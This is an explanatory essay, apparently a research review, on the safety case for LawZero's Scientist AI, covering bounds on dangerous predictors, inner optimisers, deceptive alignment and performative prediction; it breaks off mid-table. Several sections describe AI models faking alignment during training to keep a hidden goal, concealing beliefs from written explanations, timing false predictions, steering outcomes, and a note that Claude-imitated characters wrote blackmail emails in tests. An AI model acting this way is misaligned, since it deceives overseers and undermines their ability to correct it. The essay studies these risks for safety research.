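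Random networks, before any training, can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell is 10⁻¹², training would have to make dangerous networks a billion times more common before the bound reached one in a thousand.

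The proof works one band at a time. At any step, the trained predictor falls into some band. Within that band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times the dangerous fraction among random networks, and that fraction is at most R_shell. The chance is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell in every band, and so also overall. The proof assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training cannot reach predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. It doesn't show that C_bad or R_shell is small, so the case for safety depends on separate arguments about their size.

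For readers who doubt those arguments, LawZero's researchers also offer a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. If the predictor gets close enough to the posterior, it inherits the posterior's safety, provided the harm check would be adequate when run on the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues similarly claimed in 2025 that Scientist AI becomes safer as its developers add computing power, because the training objective has only one best solution. That claim contradicts the idea that capability brings goals back. But no computer can calculate the full posterior, and the simpler result doesn't specify how close the predictor must get.

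### Why training finds rare things

Capable predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely produces them. So the rarity of dangerous predictors before training is not, by itself, a reason to expect that training won't produce them.

Comparing predictors of equal loss answers part of this objection. Training pushes the loss down, and capable predictors have lower loss, so training finds them. The theorem allows for this, since it doesn't limit how quickly training can move into rare, low-loss bands. It compares dangerous predictors only with others in the same band. These all have the same training loss, so the pressure to reduce loss doesn't favour the dangerous ones.

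But training doesn't choose at random from the predictors in a band. It changes a network in small steps, and some networks are much easier to reach than others with the same loss. Suppose a network can become accurate either by building general machinery for working out how to achieve things or by accumulating thousands of separate rules of thumb. Both kinds of network could have the same loss, but training might produce the first kind far more often than random selection from the band would. If the general machinery also made a network more likely to be dangerous, C_bad would be large.

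LawZero's researchers accept that training can favour some predictors within a band, and C_bad exists to measure this. They expect it to be small because no training signal refers to harm, so training would favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something it does respond to. Such a correlation may not be so unlikely. In the discussion under *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant summarises the post as arguing that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, something that chooses actions by their results, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules. If that is right, training could favour an inner optimiser, a search process with an objective of its own, because it predicts well. Comparing predictors with equal losses therefore rules out the simplest explanation of how training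 would find dangerous ones, but it doesn't rule out selection for inner optimisers.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

LawZero's researchers argue that R_shell is small by comparing a harmful plan to a needle in a haystack. They give the example of a Scientist AI predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. They suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would require the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, for a total of 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

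The researchers give this number only to show scale, and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it assumes independence, and the errors of a neural network are often related. Suppose one predictor in a hundred underestimates how harmful flattery is to a vulnerable person. If the chatbot flatters its users, each of those predictors might approve all 10,000 replies. The dangerous fraction would then be one in a hundred. Since C_bad can't be less than one when some predictors are dangerous from the start, the theorem's upper bound on the risk could never be below 1 per cent.

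A predictor can have this flaw without having a goal, because one mistaken belief is enough to coordinate its errors. It still counts as dangerous under the theorem, since the definition refers only to the harm. A large R_shell would therefore weaken the case for safety without showing that predictors tend to have goals. R_shell could be large even if predictors had no goals.

An appendix to the safety case gives a more careful argument from geometry. It treats the predictors in a band as points on a sphere in a space with very many dimensions, where each dimension is a separate way of disagreeing with the posterior. A dangerous predictor needs an unusually large share of its error in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. This is rare among random points, because their error is usually spread almost evenly across the dimensions. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 dimensions matter,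 a random predictor would have about 1 per cent of its squared error in those 100. By the appendix's formula, the chance that it has 5 per cent or more there is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

For a real band, where the points may not be spread evenly, they propose a bound with four terms:

P(dangerous | band) ≤ exp(K_train + K_init + log N − *d*Ψ)

The last term, *d*Ψ, measures how rare the harmful patterns are, and it grows with the number of dimensions *d*. N is the number of error patterns that would produce the harm. K_init accounts for random networks being unevenly spread before training. K_train accounts for features that training responds to and that happen to be more common in dangerous predictors, such as the size of the corrections training makes. If *d*Ψ is much larger than the other three terms together, dangerous predictors are extremely rare.

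The researchers expect this because *d* is roughly the number of questions one could ask, which is astronomical, while the other terms should depend mainly on the much smaller number of errors needed for the harm. That is plausible if the network can err on each question separately, but it answers every question with the same weights, so it has far fewer independent ways to be wrong than there are questions. The researchers acknowledge that *d*Ψ can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks easily go wrong. In the flattery example, 10,000 errors lie in a single direction.

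To help settle this, LawZero's researchers propose experiments that search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it. The search is difficult because nearly all random networks predict very badly, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a trained predictor would end up. The researchers suggest using methods from statistical physics to reach the rare networks in those bands. To estimate C_bad, they propose comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether anything visible to training predicts which ones are dangerous. If so, that would be evidence that training can pick them out.

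### Exclusions and evidence

The safety case covers only dangers that arise in the predictor itself, and LawZero's researchers list many problems it leaves out. Like the 2025 plan, it excludes deliberate misuse. It also excludes single honest mistakes and cases in which someone chooses the prior or the data so that even a faithful posterior has harmful effects. The researchers leave to later work hostile questions, instructions hidden in documents, the interaction of several predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of a predictor. They don't say which harmful event the designers should choose, and they assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be false in an emergency.

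They also don't claim to have solved eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its answers may not reflect that knowledge. Requiring written explanations helps with knowledge the model can put into words, but a belief that never appears in words could still affect the answers without anyone noticing.

Some of these exclusions are reasonable for a first theorem. For example, no single result about training could also prevent misuse. Other exclusions affect any predictor that people might actually use. The accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and the researchers have not calculated how much worse a finite system would be. Hostile users will also look for the questions on which such a system fails.

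So far the support for the design comes from argument, not from tests of a working system. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and they planned to evaluate each component at increasing scales. The safety case that followed in July proposed experiments but reported none. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, on a different subject. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models as they read a particular sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a model's activity during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this to detect that it is being trained. That ability would matter for any safety argument based on how a model behaves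 in training, but the study didn't involve contextualized data or a predictor trained towards the posterior.

A relatively cheap test would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data. LawZero's researchers say the real predictor must not start from an existing model, but that such experiments could show whether their method improves on ordinary training. It would be encouraging if the model became more honest. But if it still behaved as though it had goals, the result would be harder to interpret, because the goals might come from its earlier training on ordinary text.

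Training a full-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, put LawZero's funding at about $35 million. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as Bengio believes. In response to doubts about timing, Bengio said that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering, and that the stakes justify trying even if success isn't guaranteed. Those stakes are a good reason to fund the experiments, but they don't reduce C_bad or R_shell.

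## Whether training for accuracy can produce a hidden goal

If training for accuracy tended to produce inner optimisers, it would seriously undermine the safety case for Scientist AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this could happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

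### Why accurate prediction might need search

Training can make a network perform well by tuning a rule for each situation. It can also build a general search procedure that works out an answer when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the range of strategies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs its own strategy. Building a procedure that adds *x* bits of search in every situation costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then receives

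(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that adds 10 bits in every situation uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, tuned rules alone give each situation 100 bits, while building the procedure gives each 80 + 10 = 90, so search isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 situations, tuned rules alone give each 1 bit, while building the procedure gives each 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. In general, more search helps as long as the next bit it adds per situation takes fewer than *N* bits to build, where *N* is the number of situations. *N* is enormous for a model that has to predict nearly everything people write.

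A search procedure can also be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A list of the turns through a long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze, so training that favours simple networks might produce the general solver even if it used only one maze. A model that predicts people also has to reason about planning, because people plan, and it might reuse the same machinery to make plans of its own.

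Other features of training make search less likely to develop. A limit on computing time favours ready-made rules. Training also changes a network in small steps, and part of a search procedure may be useless without the rest. Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of experiments, and they wrote mostly about reinforcement learning.

If training does produce a search procedure, the loss doesn't determine what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its score would be the same either way until it met a blue door. Similarly, a predictor's loss depends only on how accurate its outputs are, so a procedure that searches for accurate predictions would get the same loss as one that has a different goal and predicts accurately as a means to it.

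### Planning a rhyme

There is some evidence that language models plan internally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity representing "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

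So the model had picked a rhyming word and then chosen words that led to it, which is at least a simple form of planning. Anticipating a rhyme makes the words before it easier to predict, so training on text alone could plausibly produce this ability. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further as an assistant, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage was responsible. The same uncertainty applies to the map that Arghal and colleagues later recovered from GPT-OSS-20B.

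Planning a rhyme is different from having a goal in the world, because the plan concerns only the text and is finished when the line ends. Suppose an editor deletes every poem that mentions a rabbit. A system with the goal of keeping its poems from being deleted would avoid the word whenever it knew about the editor. If the system only plans rhymes, it would avoid the word if the prompt made a poem without rabbits more likely, for example by describing a poet who knew the editor's habits. To find a goal in the world, researchers would need to show that the model chooses words for their effects after someone reads them, and that it does so across prompts that don't give it the role of someone seeking those effects. The rhyme experiment didn't test for this.

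### The penalty for a deliberate error

Some critics expect a sufficiently general predictor to become a consequentialist, meaning that it would not only plan text but also choose its outputs for their results. For example, a system scored on how well it predicts a camera's images could get a perfect score by seizing the camera and covering the lens. Developers can avoid rewarding this by training the system on fixed recordings, which its outputs can't change. The critics reply that a capable predictor always makes decisions about its own computation, such as which inputs to examine and when to stop thinking, and that training has made those decisions serve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to seize the camera, they expect it to use that ability for accuracy too.

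The main objection is that training penalises any deliberate error at once. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90 per cent, and part of the network lowers the forecast to 60 per cent to make later events easier to predict. The expected logarithmic loss on that forecast rises from about 0.33 to 0.55. Later forecasts do not make up for this, because the forecast does not change the recordings. Training therefore weakens that part of the network.

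This works against a network that misbehaves during training. It doesn't directly affect one that predicts honestly until it recognises that its answers have real effects, because that network has the same training loss as an honest predictor. But a network that predicts honestly in training and then crashes on the first day of use would also have the same loss, so equal loss is not a reason to expect either one.

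The scheming network also has to develop gradually. Early versions would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort a forecast, and training would tend to weaken the scheming after each mistake. It seems easier for training to remove the scheming than to perfect it. However, this assumes that the network starts to scheme before it can reliably recognise training. If it learned to recognise training first, it might never make these mistakes.

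### Search that affects only the calculation

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* rejects six arguments that an advanced imitation learner (a model trained to predict what a person would do) would cause human extinction. The arguments come mostly from informal writing, and Cohen and Hutter restate them in their own words. Michael Cohen also co-wrote the safety case for Scientist AI.

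They first point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be imitating humans very badly. This argument doesn't apply to Scientist AI, which isn't an imitation learner. But several of their replies to the six arguments do apply, because those replies concern what any predictor might contain.

The Attention Director argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that a system needs goals to decide what to think about. In a predictor, an inner director would make those decisions to improve accuracy, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity. The argument depends on the director seeing its choices as a way to affect the outside world.

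Cohen and Hutter answer that the director could explain everything it has observed in two ways. It could assume that its choices affect only the current calculation, or that they also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it everything else. The first assumption is simpler, and the director would never have seen evidence against it, because engineers build computers so that a calculation in progress doesn't disturb the outside world.

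Cohen and Hutter argue that a good predictor's knowledge of Earth isn't enough to choose between actions, even if it includes knowledge of the computer the predictor runs on. To compare its options, the director needs to work out what would follow from choices it will never make, so it needs a rule connecting each possible choice to the physical state of the machine. Knowing about Earth doesn't supply that rule, and adding it makes the model more complicated.

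This removes the premise for a director that cares only about the accuracy of the current prediction, since nothing after the answer matters to it. But that holds only if the director has that goal, and Hubinger and colleagues argued that the loss doesn't determine the goal. A director that wanted something in the outside world would have a reason to learn how its choices affect that world.

The Rational Subroutine argument also comes from Yudkowsky. If a model can simulate a person working out how to achieve something, then some subroutine inside the model can work that out. That subroutine would discover that control over people is useful, and would therefore seek it. The argument depends on the premise that a subroutine that finds a plan will also carry it out.

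Cohen and Hutter's answer is convincing. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose a model simulates an executive who is planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The subroutine may return the right keystrokes, but no computers get made, because nothing sends the emails. The plan would take effect on its own only if the available actions were changes to the machine's own memory, and imitating the executive never requires such a plan. Someone could still connect the plan to a real email account, but then the danger would come from the larger system.

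### Learning the wrong lesson from people

A model might also misunderstand the behaviour it learns from. The Simplicity of Optimality argument, which Cohen and Hutter take from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". An imitation learner might therefore adopt the simpler description of some human actions and then pursue X in the best possible way, which could include taking over the world. The argument works only if the optimal description fits the data.

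A model of people as perfect planners doesn't fit the data, because people never behave optimally in that sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is easy to tell apart from someone who first seizes the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. Even if a few contexts contained only optimal actions, the learner would need a clumsy model of the whole dataset, in which people act like perfect planners in those contexts and like ordinary people everywhere else. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore rules out the premise of optimal behaviour for any broad record of human behaviour. Narrow records could be different, since a model trained on perfectly played chess endgames might well learn perfect play, but only within the rules of chess.

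The Character Destiny argument comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, who considers it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In it, a model comes to treat its own recent outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as expected, and the AI takes over the world. This would be lethal only if the predicted story contained a plan that works in reality.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would interpret its outputs this way unless someone set it up to. Even then, it would be predicting a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. An author can write that an AI seized control, but connecting the document to the internet wouldn't make it happen. This removes the premise for extinction, provided the model really is predicting what a human would write, but smaller harms remain possible. A human author knows how to write a blackmail email,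 and characters Claude imitated have written such emails in tests.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

The Cartesian Demon argument, the strangest of the six, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns a predictor that gives serious weight to the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings who are trying to influence it. The goal would then be part of that hypothesis, and it would affect the predictions the predictor bases on it. Christiano thinks the argument might apply to the AI systems people will actually build, but he doesn't claim that it probably will.

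The clearest setting is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can run in full. It considers every possible program that could have generated the data, gives each a starting weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and drops programs as they make wrong predictions. Some short programs describe whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce rich patterns, and argues that agents with preferences probably evolve in some such universes. Those agents might realise that somebody is using programs like theirs to predict another world. They could then make their universe's output match that world until an important decision, and send a false prediction for it.

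The agents' influence depends on the length of their program. Suppose the shortest honest program and the shortest program containing such agents have agreed on all the data so far. If the agents' program is 10 bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the honest program's weight and can shift the next prediction by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If it is 10 bits shorter, it almost completely determines the prediction. Past accuracy doesn't help distinguish the two programs, because the agents have deliberately made accurate predictions.

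The argument therefore depends on the premise that a hypothesis containing agents can be short enough to compete. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agents must choose which world to imitate, presumably from among worlds where important decisions can be influenced. A program could pick a world from the same collection directly, without simulating any agents, and they think this program would be much shorter. They add that if the explanation with agents really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

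The post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, gives one reason why the agents might still save some program length. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it allows for data from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor near someone who makes decisions. A universe of agents who care only about influencing decision-makers might supply this restriction with almost no extra bits. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about whether describing "places where decisions matter" directly takes fewer bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants would look for them.

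The post doesn't settle this, but it lists many obstacles. The agents' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without the interference it predicted. The post's guess is that the method probably isn't malign in practice. Cohen and Hutter therefore make the premise doubtful but don't eliminate it.

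Practical predictors have limited computing time, which probably excludes programs that simulate whole universes. In the discussion under the post, one participant noted that a version of the method with such limits still has a useful guarantee, because its total error can exceed that of any efficient predictor it considers by at most that predictor's length in bits. Another replied that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making one false prediction. A single well-timed error might do great harm even if the total error stays within the guaranteed limit.

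This matters more for Scientist AI than for an ordinary language model, because its designers want it to approach a Bayesian posterior that favours short descriptions. If that posterior gave much weight to hypotheses of this kind, a more accurate approximation would be more dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that the posterior might explain the data through a hidden strategic actor. The paper's result about predictors close to the posterior doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the harm check would be adequate for the posterior itself.

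### Good behaviour as a strategy

Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment argument is the most direct threat to a safety case based on training. In their example, an agent prefers corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B at the start, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and goes to B in the remaining three runs. An agent that understood this would behave well until training ended.

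Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for training to produce a hidden goal. The agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, know something about what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of being changed to go away eventually.

A predictor could learn about training quite easily. Hubinger and colleagues mention a system that forecasts technology shares and might work out its own situation from the information about AI in its data. The long-lasting objective is harder to explain. They think training is most likely to encourage one when an agent's actions have permanent effects from one run to the next, but a predictor trained on fixed data never has such effects.

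Cohen and Hutter make the same argument. Training keeps an inner agent only if it helps with the current prediction, so the agent doesn't need to represent itself as living in a world that continues afterwards. It doesn't even need a concept of itself, since existing planning programs work well without one. They also note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, and that an argument about one kind of algorithm is weak evidence about another.

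Their other objection is that a deceptive agent couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network must predict people, and during training the agent can only approve what that part produces. A component that always approves would do just as well, so repurposing the agent's parameters would improve the network. Because the agent has essentially one safe choice, it can't control how training changes thousands or millions of parameters.

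This is a good reason to expect training to gradually remove the agent, but it doesn't guarantee it. If small changes to the agent's parameters don't affect the output, training puts little pressure on them, and the agent might survive in a network with spare capacity. The agent might also share parameters with the part that makes predictions. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would still favour prediction over the agent in that case, but they acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. They make the key premise, that such an agent could form and survive training, much less plausible for a pure predictor, but they don't rule it out.

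### Beliefs that a predictor does not report

Reading a predictor's answers wouldn't necessarily reveal an inner optimiser of this kind. Bengio and colleagues hope that written explanations will help, because the probabilities in them have to fit together. If the predictor explains its estimate of *y* by referring to a statement *z*, its answers should satisfy

P(*y*) = P(*z*) P(*y* | *z*) + P(not *z*) P(*y* | not *z*)

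Suppose a predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that a valve has corroded, a 50 per cent chance that a corroded valve will burst today, and a 1 per cent chance that a sound one will. The chance of a burst should then be about 45 per cent. If the predictor gives 2 per cent instead, its estimates are inconsistent, and the training objective penalises this. But the predictor could also give 2 per cent for corrosion. The chance of a burst would then be about 2 per cent, and the whole explanation would be consistent but false.

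To keep this up, the predictor would have to misreport everything else that bears on corrosion, such as the age of the valve or the results of inspections. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser must either be visible in the written explanations or sustain such a coordinated pattern of errors. They expect these patterns to raise the loss and to be rare, and R_shell expresses this claim. The argument works well where measurements would contradict the false story, but it is weaker where the data contain few measurements, because a consistent falsehood then reduces accuracy very little.

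Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility that the weights contain an optimiser, with beliefs it never puts into words, that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Interpretability could help detect such an optimiser, since researchers in the rhyme experiment found a plan that the model hadn't yet put into words. But they knew they were looking for a rhyme and could check their finding against the next line. Someone looking for a hidden goal wouldn't know what the goal was about, and might have no output to check their finding against until the predictor acted on that goal.

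## When a prediction changes what it predicts

The argument that training removes deliberate errors assumed that forecasts can't change the recordings used to score them. But when people act on a forecast, it can change the outcome. If a central bank predicts high inflation, for example, workers may ask for higher wages and shops may raise their prices, which pushes inflation up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. In the paper's main example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that looks wrong afterwards because it led the authorities to stop the disease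 from spreading.

A forecast is a fixed point if it comes true once people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

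If the newspaper prints 30 per cent, the actual chance is about 25 per cent. Only 10, 60 and 90 per cent are fixed points, which are forecasts that match the chance they create. The newspaper could honestly print any of them, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10 per cent.

### Why low error favours a predictable world

A proper scoring rule is a score that rewards honest probabilities when forecasts have no effect on the outcome. Squared error is a common example. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected squared error is

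*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. Normally a forecaster can't affect *q*, so the best forecast is *p* = *q*. But if the forecast changes *q*, the forecaster can also reduce the error by making the outcome more certain.

Suppose an event has fixed points at 50 and 90 per cent. Both forecasts are honest, so the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent. If developers test two versions of a predictor on real readers and keep the one with the lower error, they will tend to keep the one that forecasts 90 per cent. If the event is a bank run, that choice makes it much more likely, though nobody gave the predictor that goal. The selection favours predictability rather than bank runs as such, so if the fixed points were 10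 and 50 per cent, it would favour 10. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats the most extreme version of this worry, that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

The forecast with the lowest error usually isn't even honest. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast:

chance of heads = 0.5 + μ + ε(*p* − 0.5)

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the influence of the forecast. If μ is 0.16 and ε is 0.2, the only fixed point is 70 per cent. But the expected error is lowest when the forecast is about 77 per cent, which raises the actual chance to about 71 per cent. This small exaggeration adds little error, because the error formula squares the gap between forecast and truth, and it makes the coin slightly easier to predict. The expected error falls only from 0.210 to 0.207. The gain is larger in the bank-run example,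 where the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent. Printing that forecast makes the actual chance about 95 per cent and cuts the expected error to 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 90 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the developers choose. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, developers can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, an expert paid under it could stand to earn millions of dollars near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. No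 proper scoring rule can guarantee a near-honest forecast for questions with three or more possible answers.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Any forecast above 70 per cent is too high, because these patients then get the care, and any forecast of 70 per cent or below is too low, because they don't. The forecast with the lowest expected error is exactly 70 per cent, at which they don't get the care that would save most of them.

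### Whether training finds the incentive

These results concern which forecasts score best, but training may not find those forecasts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when training does find them. In their simplest experiment, a predictor repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. Whenever it guessed more than 0.5 for one number, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. The predictor could therefore reduce its future error by making a bad guess now.

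The predictors didn't learn this trick under ordinary training, which corrected each guess using its own error. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They still measured performance by the same error, but with large populations the predictors often learned to make the bad guess. Each predictor had only two adjustable numbers, too few to hold a plan or represent a goal, so its tendency to influence its own data came from the selection process.

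Another experiment shows that avoiding this kind of selection isn't always enough. In each round, a program chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward in that round but raised it in the next. The researchers set the program to value only the immediate reward, so it should never have learned to cooperate. With Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating in the previous round, and Q-learning attributed that reward to the current choice. A learner can therefore pick up long-term behaviour from data its own actions produced, even when its objective is entirely short-term.

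Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing people an article made them more interested in its topic and affected which kinds of users came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the audience faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which somewhat supports the idea that capability matters. But the recommender was a very small network, and the researchers had built the effects on users into the simulation.

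They tried to remove the incentive by moving predictors between copies of the environment, so that each predictor's influence would benefit a different one. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. Scientist AI's consequence-invariance rule would instead prohibit selecting predictors by how well they do after release.

Hudson suggests that a predictor trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once its forecasts have real effects. This would probably require an inner optimiser that treats its influence as a way to lower its error. None of these experiments tests that possibility. The evidence that training for accuracy can lead to steering is good when a system learns from the results of its own outputs, but much weaker when it learns only from a fixed record.

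### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that a forecast can't affect the outcome used to score it. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone sees what it wrote. Its reward is

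R = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Even an oracle that badly wants a high score gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it has no readers when the score counts. The best answer is an honest estimate of what would happen if nobody saw it.

What happens when people see a prediction often differs from what happens when nobody sees it. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. So a company whose fixed amount was 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody read, but not for those people read.

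A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle can forecast a disaster, and people can prevent it without lowering the oracle's score. But someone who wants to know next year's inflation, including the effect of the published forecast, will instead learn what inflation would be if nobody saw the forecast.

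The design also restricts what people can ask. The automatic process must be able to score the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. After an erasure, nobody may ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. No answers have to be hidden in reality, but the result depends on how well the model describes a world without them.

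Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of safe answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but people still read the answer before the outcome is known. If the oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the answer true.

### Training on the past and retraining

Training only on fixed past data is simpler, but most developers retrain their models as new data arrive, and those data reflect the earlier forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes to the model affect the data little enough and the loss function has a suitable shape. Otherwise, the model may never settle. In the intensive care example, it would keep switching between a high forecast and a low one.

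When retraining does settle, the result can depend on where it began. Suppose the newspaper always prints the chance of a bank run that its previous forecast produced. If its first forecast is 55 per cent, later ones drift down to 10 per cent, but if the first is 65, they climb to 90. Every update makes the forecast match the latest evidence and none favours a run, yet a ten-point difference in the first forecast largely decides whether the bank survives.

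Avoiding the incentive to steer therefore neither prevents a predictor from having large effects nor ensures that its final forecasts are good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining settles on the model with the *highest* error after release, even though it is the best fit to the data it produces. A good track record wouldn't reveal the problem, since a newspaper that had settled at 90 per cent would look perfectly accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while making forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

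### Asking what would happen if a forecast were published

Scientist AI's designers want the predictor to predict its own influence without using it. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it "what would be the probability of *Y* if you were to output *q*?" for different values of *q*. In the bank-run example, the answer would be about 25 per cent for a forecast of 30 per cent, and 90 per cent for a forecast of 90 per cent. The predictor only has to describe each forecast's effect, so each question has one correct answer even when there are several fixed points. Ordinary code in the scaffold then compares the answers and selects what to publish. Bengio and colleagues require this code to use explicit criteria that people can audit.

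This moves the choice from the training process to the people who write the scaffold, and different rules lead to very different results in the bank-run example:

| Rule for choosing the forecast | Published forecast | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error | 100% | 95% |
| Lowest expected squared error among fixed points | 10% or 90% (a tie) | Same as forecast |
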